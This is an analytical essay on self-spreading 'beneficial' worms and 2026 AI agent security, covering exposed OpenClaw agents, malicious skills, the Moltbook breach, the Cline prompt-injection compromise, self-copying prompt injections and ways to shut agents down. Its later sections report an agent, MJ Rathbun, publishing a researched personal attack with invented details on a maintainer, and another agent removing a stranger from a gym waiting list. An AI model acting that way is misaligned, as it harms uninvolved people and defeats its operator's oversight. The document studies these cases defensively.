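The White Team, the anonymous group that wrote Linux.Wifatch, said they got the idea from reading about the census. Like the census program, theirs entered home routers and similar devices through weak or factory-set passwords. It then removed other harmful software and told owners to change their passwords. Infected devices passed updates to one another so that the program could recognise new threats.

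Symantec reported on Wifatch in 2015 and noted that nobody had used it for malicious actions. This is better evidence of intent than the White Team's account, because Symantec had no reason to flatter them. Wifatch still left router owners dependent on strangers. It could deliver new instructions to thousands of routers, and those instructions could be harmful if the White Team changed their minds, made a mistake or lost control of it.

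The message about passwords was more useful than ikee's picture of Rick Astley, but people rarely log in to a router once it works, so many owners probably never saw it. Any who did would have had to decide whether to believe a notice left by an intruder.

On October 5, 2015, the White Team published Wifatch's code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Outsiders could then check what the program did, but people with worse intentions also had a working example. The census author had faced the same choice and kept the code private. Neither decision is obviously right, but the risk of publishing was real, since criminals seem to have borrowed from ikee.

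There is no good estimate of how much Wifatch slowed the owners' connections or how much time they spent investigating it. It is also unclear when the last copies stopped running. The White Team, like the other two authors, apparently faced no charges.

### Cohen's case and Bontchev's conditions

People were arguing about helpful self-spreading code long before Welchia. Fred Cohen, a computer scientist who developed much of the early theory of viruses, wrote *A Case for Benevolent Viruses* in 1991. According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school, he had in mind "maintenance viruses" that would do an administrator's routine work, such as deleting old files, freeing disk space and checking for errors. He also imagined programs that would move around a network and take up hardware as they needed it, much as the PARC worm had. WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and Leeches* (2008) reports that people who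 fight malware generally disliked such ideas.

Cohen's design was more careful than that reaction suggests. As Bontchev describes it, a maintenance virus would enter a machine only if it found a particular file that an administrator had created there as an invitation. Removing the file would shut the virus down. The program would also track how much work its copies did and kill the unproductive ones to keep their numbers down.

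Bontchev, then a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they thought a beneficial virus was a bad idea. In 1994 he sorted their answers into twelve objections. The first was that an author cannot control a virus, because he cannot predict where it will go or test it on every system it might reach. A virus also wastes memory and processor time, can disrupt other software, and is hard to correct once it has spread. Antivirus programs would have to distinguish good viruses from bad ones. In most cases, an ordinary program could do the same job without copying itself.

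The first ethical and legal objection was that a virus changes other people's data without permission, which is illegal in many countries. Another was that a machine might lose technical support after a stranger had altered it. Bontchev tells of a lawyer with poor sight whose PC caught a fairly harmless virus. The company that made his large-type software refused to help him until he had removed the virus and reinstalled the software. Other people could also turn a good virus into a bad one, and virus writers were already citing Cohen to excuse what they did. The last two objections were that users fear losing control of their machines and that the word "virus" puts them off.

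Asking for permission doesn't always solve the problem. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that must run an urgent program to keep a patient alive. If a virus stops to ask whether it may infect the program and nobody is there to answer, the delay could kill the patient.

He therefore proposed that the owner should request the program rather than be asked to accept it. Both sides would prove who they were with digital signatures, a mathematical check that a message is genuine. The program would do nothing without a valid invitation. It would use very little of the machine's capacity and leave other software alone, and every copy would update or shut down when it received a signed order to do so. It would also need a job that was easier to do by copying itself.

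Bontchev thought that a system some antivirus companies already used came close to meeting these conditions. When someone logged in to a company's network, the system checked whether their computer had the latest antivirus software and offered to copy it over. The user could refuse, but then couldn't use the network. He admitted that most people wouldn't call this a virus.

Cohen and Bontchev disagreed less than it seemed. Bontchev blamed much of the dispute on definitions, because Cohen's definition of a virus was broad enough to include a program that copied the disk it was stored on. They did disagree about whether maintenance viruses were worth having. Bontchev objected that machines could already delete their own temporary files on a schedule, and that Cohen's virus had no reliable way to prove its identity or check that an invitation was real. But both men's designs required an invitation,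 so Cohen's argument doesn't support Welchia, Wifatch or the census.

### How the objections hold up

The objection about waste applies strongly to Welchia but only weakly to the census. Welchia's searches brought large networks to a halt, whereas the census author set a limit for each device and seems to have kept to it. Careful authors can greatly reduce the load, even without the owners' cooperation.

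The people who released these programs also had different amounts of control over them afterward. Nobody could recall Welchia, but the census author could see which devices were running the program and tell them what to do. The White Team could at least send updates. This control helped the devices' owners only if the people who had it were competent and well meaning, which the owners had no way to check.

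Compatibility is a bigger problem than the census suggests, even though the census ran mostly smoothly. Its author avoided rare devices because nobody could tell remotely what all of them were for. Welchia did not screen its targets this way, and it infected cash machines. The Navy was testing the patch because patches sometimes break things, and Welchia's author took the decision to install it away from the people who would have had to deal with the consequences.

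In *Benevolent Worms*, a 2008 post, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls a plan by Microsoft researchers to spread updates from computer to computer "a stupid idea" that returns every few years. Bontchev's objection that ordinary software can do the job applies to a company that can already reach its customers. It is weaker for old routers that their manufacturers and owners have forgotten. It applies partly to the census, because an academic project had already produced a comparable but much less detailed map of the internet's addresses in 2006.

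The best argument for repairing machines without consent is that neglected ones put other people at risk. A computer infected with Blaster attacks other people's computers, and some owners may never install the patch. Ian Hameroff of Computer Associates objected in eWeek that Welchia was like a doctor who makes house calls uninvited and whose qualifications nobody can be sure of.

The comparison isn't quite decisive, because public health officials sometimes act without a patient's agreement when a disease is contagious. But those officials have legal authority, and a patient can find out who they are, complain and perhaps get compensation. The owners of infected machines couldn't do any of that, because all three authors stayed anonymous, as some operators of AI agents would in 2026. Nobody was held responsible for the queues in Vancouver or for any routers that failed.

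All three releases are therefore open to the objection that the machines' owners did not consent, however carefully the worms' authors behaved. Wifatch's authors could have done no damage and still been wrong to enter the routers. How wrong depends on what else could have protected those routers and the people they might have been used to attack, and the White Team may have had a reasonable case on that point. Welchia's author had a much weaker case, since Microsoft's patch was only weeks old and organisations like the Navy were already preparing to install it.

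### Using data that nobody agreed to give

After the census author published the data, other researchers had to decide whether they could use it. Mark Schloesser, a researcher at Rapid7, told SecurityWeek that the collection method was "highly illegal in most countries". Rapid7 nevertheless called the project interesting research for both its findings and its techniques. Morgan Marquis-Boire, another security researcher, held that data is data, and told Wired that he considered the project "more like rogue academia rather than criminal activity".

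Shukla was discussing the census publicly within six months, and academics analysed parts of the data and debated whether releasing it might do harm. The break-ins couldn't be undone by then, and reading the published file didn't add to them. The data might also help defenders see how many devices were exposed and press manufacturers to stop shipping them with the same password.

Part of the case against using the data is that if a break-in earns its author citations and admiration, the next person has more reason to try one. The White Team's story gives this worry some support, but they said the paper itself inspired them, and they could have read it even if every academic had ignored the data.

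The survey's reliability is also in question because some of the borrowed devices sat behind equipment that redirected their probes, which made empty parts of the internet look occupied. The author says it was possible to filter out almost all of these false replies, but other researchers couldn't repeat the survey in the same way without breaking into the devices again.

Neither the owners of the borrowed devices nor the far larger number of people whose addresses those devices probed had agreed to take part in the census. The risk to them depends on which part of the data a researcher uses. A count of the printers exposed to the internet reveals nothing about any one owner in either group, but publishing a list of the printers' addresses could lead an attacker straight to them.

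## OpenClaw and Moltbook, 2026

The census author found badly protected devices by logging in to them. In January 2026, security companies began counting a new kind of exposed machine, those running OpenClaw, the best-known self-hosted agent. They looked for its control panel and didn't break in. Most of these machines probably belonged to people who had installed OpenClaw on purpose. Many had given it access to their email, files and chat accounts, so a stranger who took over the agent could do far more with it than with a router.

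### From a weekend project to mass use

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, he calls it a weekend project that started as "WhatsApp Relay". He renamed it Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider. It became Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after a 5 a.m. brainstorm with users, and OpenClaw by the end of that week. Scammers exploited the confusion to launch a fake cryptocurrency that reached a total value of $16 million, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

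By then the project had more than 100,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* puts the total at about 388,000 by August 26. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and a non-profit foundation funded partly by OpenAI now looks after the program.

Stars measure interest better than use. OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, from mid-2026, mentions "4.5 million new claws being born every week". If each were a new operator, that would make 234 million in a year, so the figure probably includes many short-lived or repeated installations. The foundation also says that many users had never written code before. In that respect they resemble the owners of the iPhones that ikee infected.

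Owners connected OpenClaw to much more than email and files. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) also mentions calendars and shopping. Others linked it to smart-home devices and food delivery. The ADM+S Centre mentions skills for trading on financial markets and for automating the owner's dating.

### Counting the exposed agents

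OpenClaw's control panel normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. The project recommends an encrypted connection for remote access. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that some operators instead put the panel directly on the public internet.

The first release with a control panel came out on January 5. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys could see two exposed panels six days later. On January 25 a security researcher found hundreds and got access to credentials through them, according to MITRE (2026), a US research organisation. Censys counted 21,639 on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. That is a doubling roughly every day and a half, and it came from people setting up the program, not from anything copying itself.

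The counts of exposed instances published after that are hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the security company SecurityScorecard's count of 40,214. On February 12, Constantinescu (2026) reported more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. He called this a sharp jump from counts reported the same day and took it as a sign that OpenClaw was spreading at an alarming rate.

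Real growth can hardly explain a tripling within a day, since even at the pace of late January it would have taken more than two days. According to Penligent, a security company that compared the counts, SecurityScorecard's figures came from a live dashboard that refreshed every 15 minutes. SecurityScorecard's scan was probably still finding installations that had been online for a while.

The companies also counted different things. Censys searched for web pages whose title matched either of the control panel's two earlier names, so it would have missed a panel with any other title. SecurityScorecard counted installations, several of which can share an internet address. It found 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses. Neither method finds an agent whose operator reaches it through an encrypted connection, so counts of exposed agents leave out some agents in use.

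| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Exposed installations or panels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 | Censys |
| January 27 to February 8 | Bitsight | over 30,000 | Penligent |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| February 12 | SecurityScorecard | over 135,000 | Constantinescu |
| April 7 | Censys | 85,478 | Pogorelec |
| July | Censys | over 54,000 | Sabin |

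The highest figure, almost half a million, is also the least reliable. According to Claw Times, Etay Maor of Cato Networks got it from a live search of Censys data during an interview at the RSAC 2026 security conference. Censys's own figure for April 7 was about a sixth of that, so Maor's search may have included pages that weren't control panels. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* repeats an estimate of between 65,000 and 180,000 servers, a range that is probably so wide because little was known about the true number.

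The newest count, from a Censys report published in October with data up to July, is more than 54,000 control panels, over a third fewer than in April (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Some operators may have moved their panels out of public view, and others may have lost interest and switched their agents off, but the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

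Most of the control panels Censys found in January still asked for a token, a secret code that works like a password, so a stranger who reached one couldn't necessarily use it. They were much safer than ikee's targets, which all had the same factory-set password. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it found as vulnerable, but it linked only 549 of them, or about 1.4%, to earlier breaches.

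The counts can also understate the danger, because an agent could be at risk without an exposed panel. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page take control of an agent on the visitor's own machine, even if nobody could reach that machine from outside. The project fixed the flaw in late January, a few days before the public announcement, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

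### Harmful skills and optional protections

Operators can also let an attacker in by installing a skill. ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills, accepts submissions from strangers, and criminals have used it to distribute malware. On June 25, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a new group of malicious skills, including two that installed software for stealing information from Macs. Such a skill isn't a worm, because someone has to choose to install it. It is more like the greeting card of 1987, which did nothing until the recipient ran it, except that the thief doesn't need the victim to pass the skill on.

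The project now uses outside tools to scan every skill on ClawHub. OpenClaw's blog describes successive agreements with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Chinese technology company Tencent. NVIDIA's scanner looks for hidden instructions, and each skill has a card explaining what it does and where it came from. The scanning produces many false alarms. Steinberger wrote in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged. It is harder to know how many harmful skills got through.

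The same post is his main reply to people who call OpenClaw insecure. Between January 10 and April 30, the project received 1,309 security reports. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that senders had marked critical. He complains that many of the invalid reports showed only that an agent can run commands.

His figures show that many of the scarier reports were wrong, but his own team decided which reports were invalid, under a trust model in which much risky behaviour counts as intended. The 535 reports published in 110 days still average nearly five a day, for a program that many people had connected to their email.

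An outside audit gives a more reassuring picture of the later versions. The security firm Trail of Bits, working through an OpenAI initiative, confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The project fixed those that needed action. One lesson from the audit was that a long-running agent needs its permissions checked again as it works. Otherwise it could continue a task it had already begun after its operator had withdrawn its access.

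The project has also added protections that operators must switch on themselves. Version 2.0, from August, has a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. A mode that checks an agent's commands against a set of rules and can refer some of them to a person is also off by default. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to find a default that is both convenient and safe enough, and users complained when the project restricted what agents could reach.

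Optional protections mostly help operators who already know they need them. Nearly all the iPhone owners in Towns's scan had kept the default password, so few newcomers seem likely to look for a sandbox in the settings.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened on January 27, 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days it claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Some posts were about how agents could talk in private, and others were hostile to humans.

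Fortune (2026) concluded that Moltbook, the "front page of the agent internet", was "mostly just a hall of mirrors". The security company Wiz found in the site's database that about 17,000 owners were behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple script, and that a person could post while posing as an agent. The site had no way to tell whether a post came from an agent or a person.

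That undermines the most dramatic readings of Moltbook. A post about escaping human control might have come from an agent, an agent whose owner had told it to write something alarming, or a person having fun. The number of agents is also a poor guide to how far an outbreak could spread, because many of the accounts may never have read anything, and an owner who ran 88 agents could have stopped all of them at once.

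Wiz could see those numbers because the database was open to everybody. Within minutes of looking, Wiz's researchers could read every agent's login token, about 35,000 email addresses, and thousands of private messages. In some of those messages, agents had shared keys for other services, including OpenAI's. Someone with the tokens could have posted as any agent on the site.

Moltbook's founder had said publicly that he "didn't write a single line of code" and had left it all to AI. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that this was why the database had no security at all. The weakness was one setting that an experienced developer would have checked. Like Morris and Towns, the founder doesn't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone, but all three launched something without a good idea of what it would do once strangers were involved.

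Outsiders could also change posts, which was more dangerous than reading them. Agents that visit Moltbook read each other's posts, so any post can carry a prompt injection. Anyone could post one openly by registering an agent, but the flaw would also have let them hide instructions in a popular post that thousands of agents were already reading. Wiz confirmed that outsiders could edit posts by making a harmless change to one, but this isn't evidence that anyone else had done so.

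Wiz first wrote to the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the last gap was closed at 01:00 the next morning. The first repair protected the tokens and email addresses but left posts open to editing for another hour and a quarter. Three hours is quick for a small site, and much quicker than most owners of exposed machines manage, but the maintainer had not noticed the problem before outsiders pointed it out.

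### The Cline package and the gym waiting list

Early in 2026 an attacker altered the software package for Cline, an AI coding tool, so that it also installed OpenClaw with full access to the machine. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) reports that about 4,000 machines received it before anyone noticed. The attacker got in through a prompt injection against an agent that reviewed proposed changes to the code.

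All 4,000 installations came from one altered package and none passed the program on, so the average number of new copies each copy made (R) was zero. Correcting the package stopped new installations, but the agents already installed were still a problem because their owners had never asked for them and would have had no reason to look for them.

The attacker doesn't seem to have given these agents anything to do. The attack might have been a joke, a demonstration, or preparation for something that never happened. The missing payload is weak evidence of good intentions, as it was with the older worms, especially since the attacker broke into someone else's project to plant the program.

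The second incident affected one person. On August 10, Bonk (2026) reported in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* that an agent had also removed someone from the gym's waiting list. If the report is right, the harm was small, but the person who lost the place had never installed an agent or agreed to deal with one. An operator who asks for a place in a full class probably expects the agent to keep checking for cancellations. An agent with enough access may instead remove the people ahead, which the operator may not have thought to forbid. Morris and Towns mostly misjudged how many copies of their worms there would be, whereas here a single agent was enough to cause harm.

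### The comparison with 1988

A week after Moltbook opened, Edwards (2026) compared the situation to the Morris worm in the Ars Technica article *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*. In both cases, people had connected large numbers of machines with known weaknesses, and something could spread between them faster than its author expected. This time it might be text that gets each agent to pass it on.

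His account of 1988 is slightly oversimplified. It repeats the 10% guess and the doubtful story that Morris was measuring the internet. It also blames a clogged network for delaying a warning, when the delay happened because the managers of a relay computer had shut it down.

The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves out that the present problem is harder to fix. In 1988 Keith Bostic posted a fix for one of the worm's routes within hours, and a machine with that fix was safe from that route. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, and Steinberger called it "an industry-wide unsolved problem" when he announced OpenClaw's name.

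Lemmer-Webber, a free-software developer, reached a similar conclusion in a post on March 5, without mentioning 1988. Lemmer-Webber predicts that the first agent worm will start in an open-source project that uses AI to review or write code, and will use the passwords and keys it finds on each machine to reach other projects. Because a language model would choose how to attack, the worm could try something different each time and would be harder to recognise. As evidence, Lemmer-Webber cites the Cline incident, a series of automated attacks on software projects, and the MJ Rathbun case, in which an agent published a hostile article about a developer.

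The predicted route resembles that of the Morris worm, which Lemmer-Webber does not mention. That worm also moved between machines whose users had arranged to trust each other. An agent's operator creates the same kind of trust by connecting the agent to several accounts. Lemmer-Webber doubts that sandboxes can fully solve this, because an agent tends to mix together all its permissions.

People who think the alarm is excessive have several good points. Most of Moltbook's apparent population was not real, and most exposed panels required a token. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, reported serious failures after twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objects that the researchers had disabled the safeguards and given the agents wide access without a sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. He concludes that each agent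 should serve one trusted person.

His objection is only partly convincing. He did not design OpenClaw to take orders from twenty strangers. But its defaults let commands run without approval, and the newer sandbox is off unless the operator turns it on, so an ordinary installation may not be as different from the researchers' as he suggests. Even an agent with one trusted owner reads web pages and messages from people its owner has never met.

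The strongest evidence for his view is that the predicted worm was slow to arrive. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September, more than six months after Lemmer-Webber's post, OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that copied themselves between agents, but only in simulations and with no effect outside them. The delay suggests that "months away, if that" was too confident about the date. It is weaker evidence that the danger was overstated, since the simulations also showed that the basic mechanism can work.

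### Who could switch the agents off

If harmful instructions started spreading between hobbyists' agents on Moltbook, the site could delete the posts or close for a few hours, as MySpace did in 2005. But every copy of the Samy worm was on MySpace's servers, whereas an agent that has read a Moltbook post may keep the text in its long-term memory and send it on by email or chat. Closing Moltbook would stop the instructions from spreading through the site but leave any saved copies on the owners' machines.

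The OpenClaw project could remove a harmful skill from ClawHub and publish a new version of the program. It might also add a warning to the instructions that every agent receives. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports tests in which a one-paragraph warning cut the spread almost to zero. But Claw Times points out that OpenClaw had no central kill switch and no way to update all installations together. Each owner would have to install the new version, and some never would. Pogorelec reports that for four widely used business products, the share of machines running the oldest versions barely changed in more than two years, probably because people had abandoned those machines.

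The project could build a stop mechanism, but many users would dislike it. OpenClaw's slogan is "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules", and a switch would give the foundation, or anyone who broke into it, power over a huge number of agents. The White Team had this kind of power over the routers running Wifatch. A signed order that could only stop an agent would be less dangerous than one that could give it new instructions, and Bontchev proposed something similar for beneficial viruses in 1994. But anyone who maintains one of the 81,000 separate copies of OpenClaw's code listed on GitHub could still remove the switch.

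Owners have the most direct control because they can turn off the machine, but they first have to know that something is wrong. They have little chance to notice when an agent works overnight or in the background. The owners of the 4,000 machines in the Cline incident didn't know they had an agent. Some agents run on rented servers, which the hosting company can disconnect without waiting for the owner. Censys found that at least 30% of the installations it saw in January appeared to be on Alibaba's cloud service, although it warned that its view was probably skewed.

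In early 2026, the companies that supplied the language models had the broadest power to stop these agents. Edwards argued that Anthropic and OpenAI held a kill switch because OpenClaw mostly ran on their models. An agent can't choose its next action until the model replies, so a company can halt it by refusing its requests, without accessing the owner's machine or knowing where it is. Refusing requests is the closest equivalent hobbyist agents have to the stop message at PARC.

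Cutting off access to the model is a much blunter tool, though. At PARC, Shoch and Hupp could stop everything because they would lose only a worm. A model provider would have to pick out the infected agents from the ones booking tables and answering email, or cut off every OpenClaw user and accept the complaints. It might also block the wrong customer, since an attacker can run an agent on a stolen key like those Wiz found in Moltbook's messages. And if one company blocks an agent, its owner can connect it to another company's model.

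The switch also doesn't work on agents that run open-weight models at home, because no outside company can refuse their requests. Running OpenClaw this way has become easier over the year. NVIDIA offers a single command that installs it together with open models on the owner's hardware, and the project has simplified the setup of local models on some Windows PCs. Owners have good reasons to want this, including privacy and cost.

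Suppose each infected agent passes the instructions to two others on average, so that R is 2, and agents mix at random. If the providers supply the models for 80% of agents and block all of those agents before they can pass anything on, R falls to 0.4 and the outbreak dies out. If they supply only 40%, the same response leaves R at 1.2, and the instructions keep spreading among the rest until owners turn their agents off.

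## The MJ Rathbun agent, 2026

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had declined its code. Its sole operator could have turned it off at any time but left it running for six more days. The agent did not copy itself, so it wasn't a worm. Like the people who released the worms, though, its operator was running an experiment, paid little attention, stayed anonymous and was slow to stop it. If harmful instructions spread to thousands of hobbyists' agents, no single person could stop them all.

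### From declined code to a personal attack

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is the first of four posts in which Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, tells the story of the MJ Rathbun agent. AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, so the maintainers required any new code to involve a human who understood the change.

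The agent had a GitHub account and kept a blog. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), dated February 10, it describes its first try at a small speed improvement. It had replaced one function in 52 places across 20 files, and the project's automated checks failed almost at once because the replacement didn't work for every shape of data. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) describes a smaller change to three places where the replacement was safe. In the agent's test, the change cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

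Shambaugh closed the request. The account's website identified it as an AI agent, and Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the profile had a suspicious string of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which suggested OpenClaw. The project had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself, and writing it up for a newcomer took him longer than making the change would have. In later discussion, the maintainers decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone. One reader of the blog objected that Shambaugh could have avoided the drama by giving that reason at the start, but the maintainers hadn't yet come to that conclusion when he closed the request.

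The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh in its title. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and of protecting a "little fiefdom". To make him look like a hypocrite, it had searched his record on the project and found that the maintainers had accepted a 25% speedup of his, while he turned down the agent's 36% speedup. It had also searched the internet for personal information about him, and it presented some invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link to the article on the closed request. In *Two Hours of War* it called this a "counterattack" and listed "research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

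Shambaugh and a reader, Robert Lehmann, later worked out the timing from GitHub's activity records. The third post on The Shamblog reports that the agent was active around the clock for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. The agent published an apology during the same period but left the attack online.

The article persuaded a fair number of people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is an impression, and the comments were about him, but he had little reason to exaggerate how many people were against him.

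Ars Technica then covered the story with fabricated quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and admitted that an AI tool had produced them. According to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), the site retracted the article and dismissed one of its authors, Benj Edwards, who had recently compared Moltbook to the Morris worm. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working. Readers knew which publication had made the mistake, and the reporter apologised under his own name. At that point nobody had admitted to running MJ Rathbun.

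### Five to ten words at a time

In mid-February the operator, still anonymous, published a statement on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific programs, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent set its own reminders to look for new projects and check for replies.

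The fourth post on The Shamblog quotes much of the statement. The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They might ask what code the agent had fixed, or whether there was anything new on the blog. When the agent told them that someone had commented on its work, they usually handed the decision back with a reply like "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator also used the blog to monitor the agent. They had told it to write often about its work so that they could read the posts instead of dealing with messages. But the agent's posts went public without the operator's review, so even if the operator had checked the blog every hour, they would have seen the attack only after it was published.

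The operator denied ordering the attack or seeing it in advance. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences make sense only if "not" was left out. After the agent reported that people were reacting badly to the article, the operator told it, "you should act more professional", and says they told it nothing else.

By their own account, the operator knew fairly early that something had gone wrong. They could have asked to see the article, taken it down or paused the agent. They didn't explain in their statement why they let the agent run for six more days.

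### An ordinary personality file

An OpenClaw agent has a "soul" document, a text file that describes the character it should play. The file the operator published described MJ Rathbun as important and as a god of scientific programming. The agent's instructions were to hold strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, swear when that suited the moment and support free speech. The file also included a rule against being obnoxious or leaking private information.

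Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually have to "jailbreak" it, which means getting around its safety training with elaborate role-play or strange strings of text. This file, he found, only described a character in plain English. He quotes another blogger, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration" but suspected that the lines about being a god and about free speech had triggered the agent's behavior.

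It is unclear how much the file contributed to the attack. Many people have probably given agents a similar character without this result, and nobody has published a test that runs the same file many times to measure how often an attack follows. The file also included a rule against being obnoxious, which didn't prevent the attack. One commenter, Curtis, wrote that a text prompt used as the only safety layer works as a suggestion rather than a firewall.

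Curtis was advertising his own tool, which holds an agent's important actions until a person approves them. He argued that the attack would have remained a draft. That seems right, but somebody still has to read the drafts, and an operator who answers "dont ask me" might have approved this one unread.

It isn't clear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard version invites the agent to revise it. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Some lines read like AI writing, while others contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your" for "You're". The file told the agent to tell its user about any changes, so either the agent didn't, the operator took little notice, or the operator wrote the lines and would prefer not to admit it. Earlier versions of the file could settle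 the question. Shambaugh had asked for its history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

### Who decided on the attack?

Shambaugh puts a 75% probability on the agent having written and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human posing as an agent. The 75% covers both an agent whose operator had written it a combative character and an agent that had drifted into one by editing its own file. He thinks what happened was somewhere between those two.

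His best evidence against a human impostor is the 59 hours and the speed at which long, heavily researched posts appeared. The posts read like AI writing, while the operator's own statement has spelling mistakes and a different voice. The statement also has curly apostrophes, as a word processor produces, where the agent's posts have straight ones.

This evidence does much less to rule out an operator who gave the order. The activity records show that nobody could have steered the agent the whole time, but a single short message in the eighth hour wouldn't show up in them. Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss in March, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone could have been steering part of the time. The style of the posts shows that a model wrote them, but the operator could have asked it to.

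Shambaugh has other reasons to doubt that the operator ordered the attack. There was little sign beforehand that the article would attract attention. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. He also thinks the operator was probably absent, because the article stayed online after the apology. But the operator admits to hearing about the bad reaction and sending a reply, so they could have been paying attention and left the article up. The agent commented that guidance had come only after the incident, but in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight.

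The case for a directed attack rests mostly on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous and may have made up both the statement and the personality file. No public records exist of the messages they sent. They waited six days to speak, and Shambaugh found their apology half-hearted. They may have wanted attention for a fashionable technology. A financial motive is also possible, because someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story became popular on the discussion site Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely to have launched it.

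Some of Shambaugh's readers thought human involvement was more likely than he did. One, Évelyne, found the attack too different from the rest of the blog and suspected an operator who identified with the character and felt hurt when Shambaugh turned it down. Another responded to his point that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. This reader wrote that nobody would need to ask for a smear, because asking for an emotional argument against discrimination would be enough.

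The doubts about whether there was an agent come largely from Moltbook. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls MJ Rathbun "the alleged AI agent" and points to the people who had posed as agents there. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans were behind 54% of Moltbook's activity. But keeping up code submissions, replies and blog posts day and night for 59 hours would take a person far more effort than faking a post, so a 5% chance that there was no agent seems about right.

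An autonomous attack is still the most likely explanation, but 75% may be slightly too high when so much of the account comes from the person with the most to gain from it. Shambaugh says the answer makes little difference because both possibilities are bad: people can now easily order personal attacks, or agents will produce them unasked. That is fair for anyone worried about being the next target, but the answer matters a lot for judging the operator. If the operator ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool, unlike the actions of people like Morris and Towns, who didn't set out to hurt a particular person.

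### A sandbox that protected its owner

As a precaution, the operator ran the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and gave it its own accounts. If it had deleted files or fallen for a prompt injection, the operator's documents and email should have been safe. As far as anyone knows, the sandbox worked as intended.

The agent harmed Shambaugh by publishing an article and posting a comment, both of which it could do with the accounts the operator had given it. A sandbox that blocked all outside contact would have protected him, but it would also have stopped the agent from offering code to anyone. The operator could have let the agent submit code while holding back its blog posts, or let it write about software but not about named people. Those limits would have protected strangers, though they would have been less convenient for the operator.

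The PARC researchers had built their worm so that it couldn't touch other people's disks. MJ Rathbun's sandbox protected only the operator's data, and the agent's separate accounts also made it hard for anyone it harmed to find out who was responsible.

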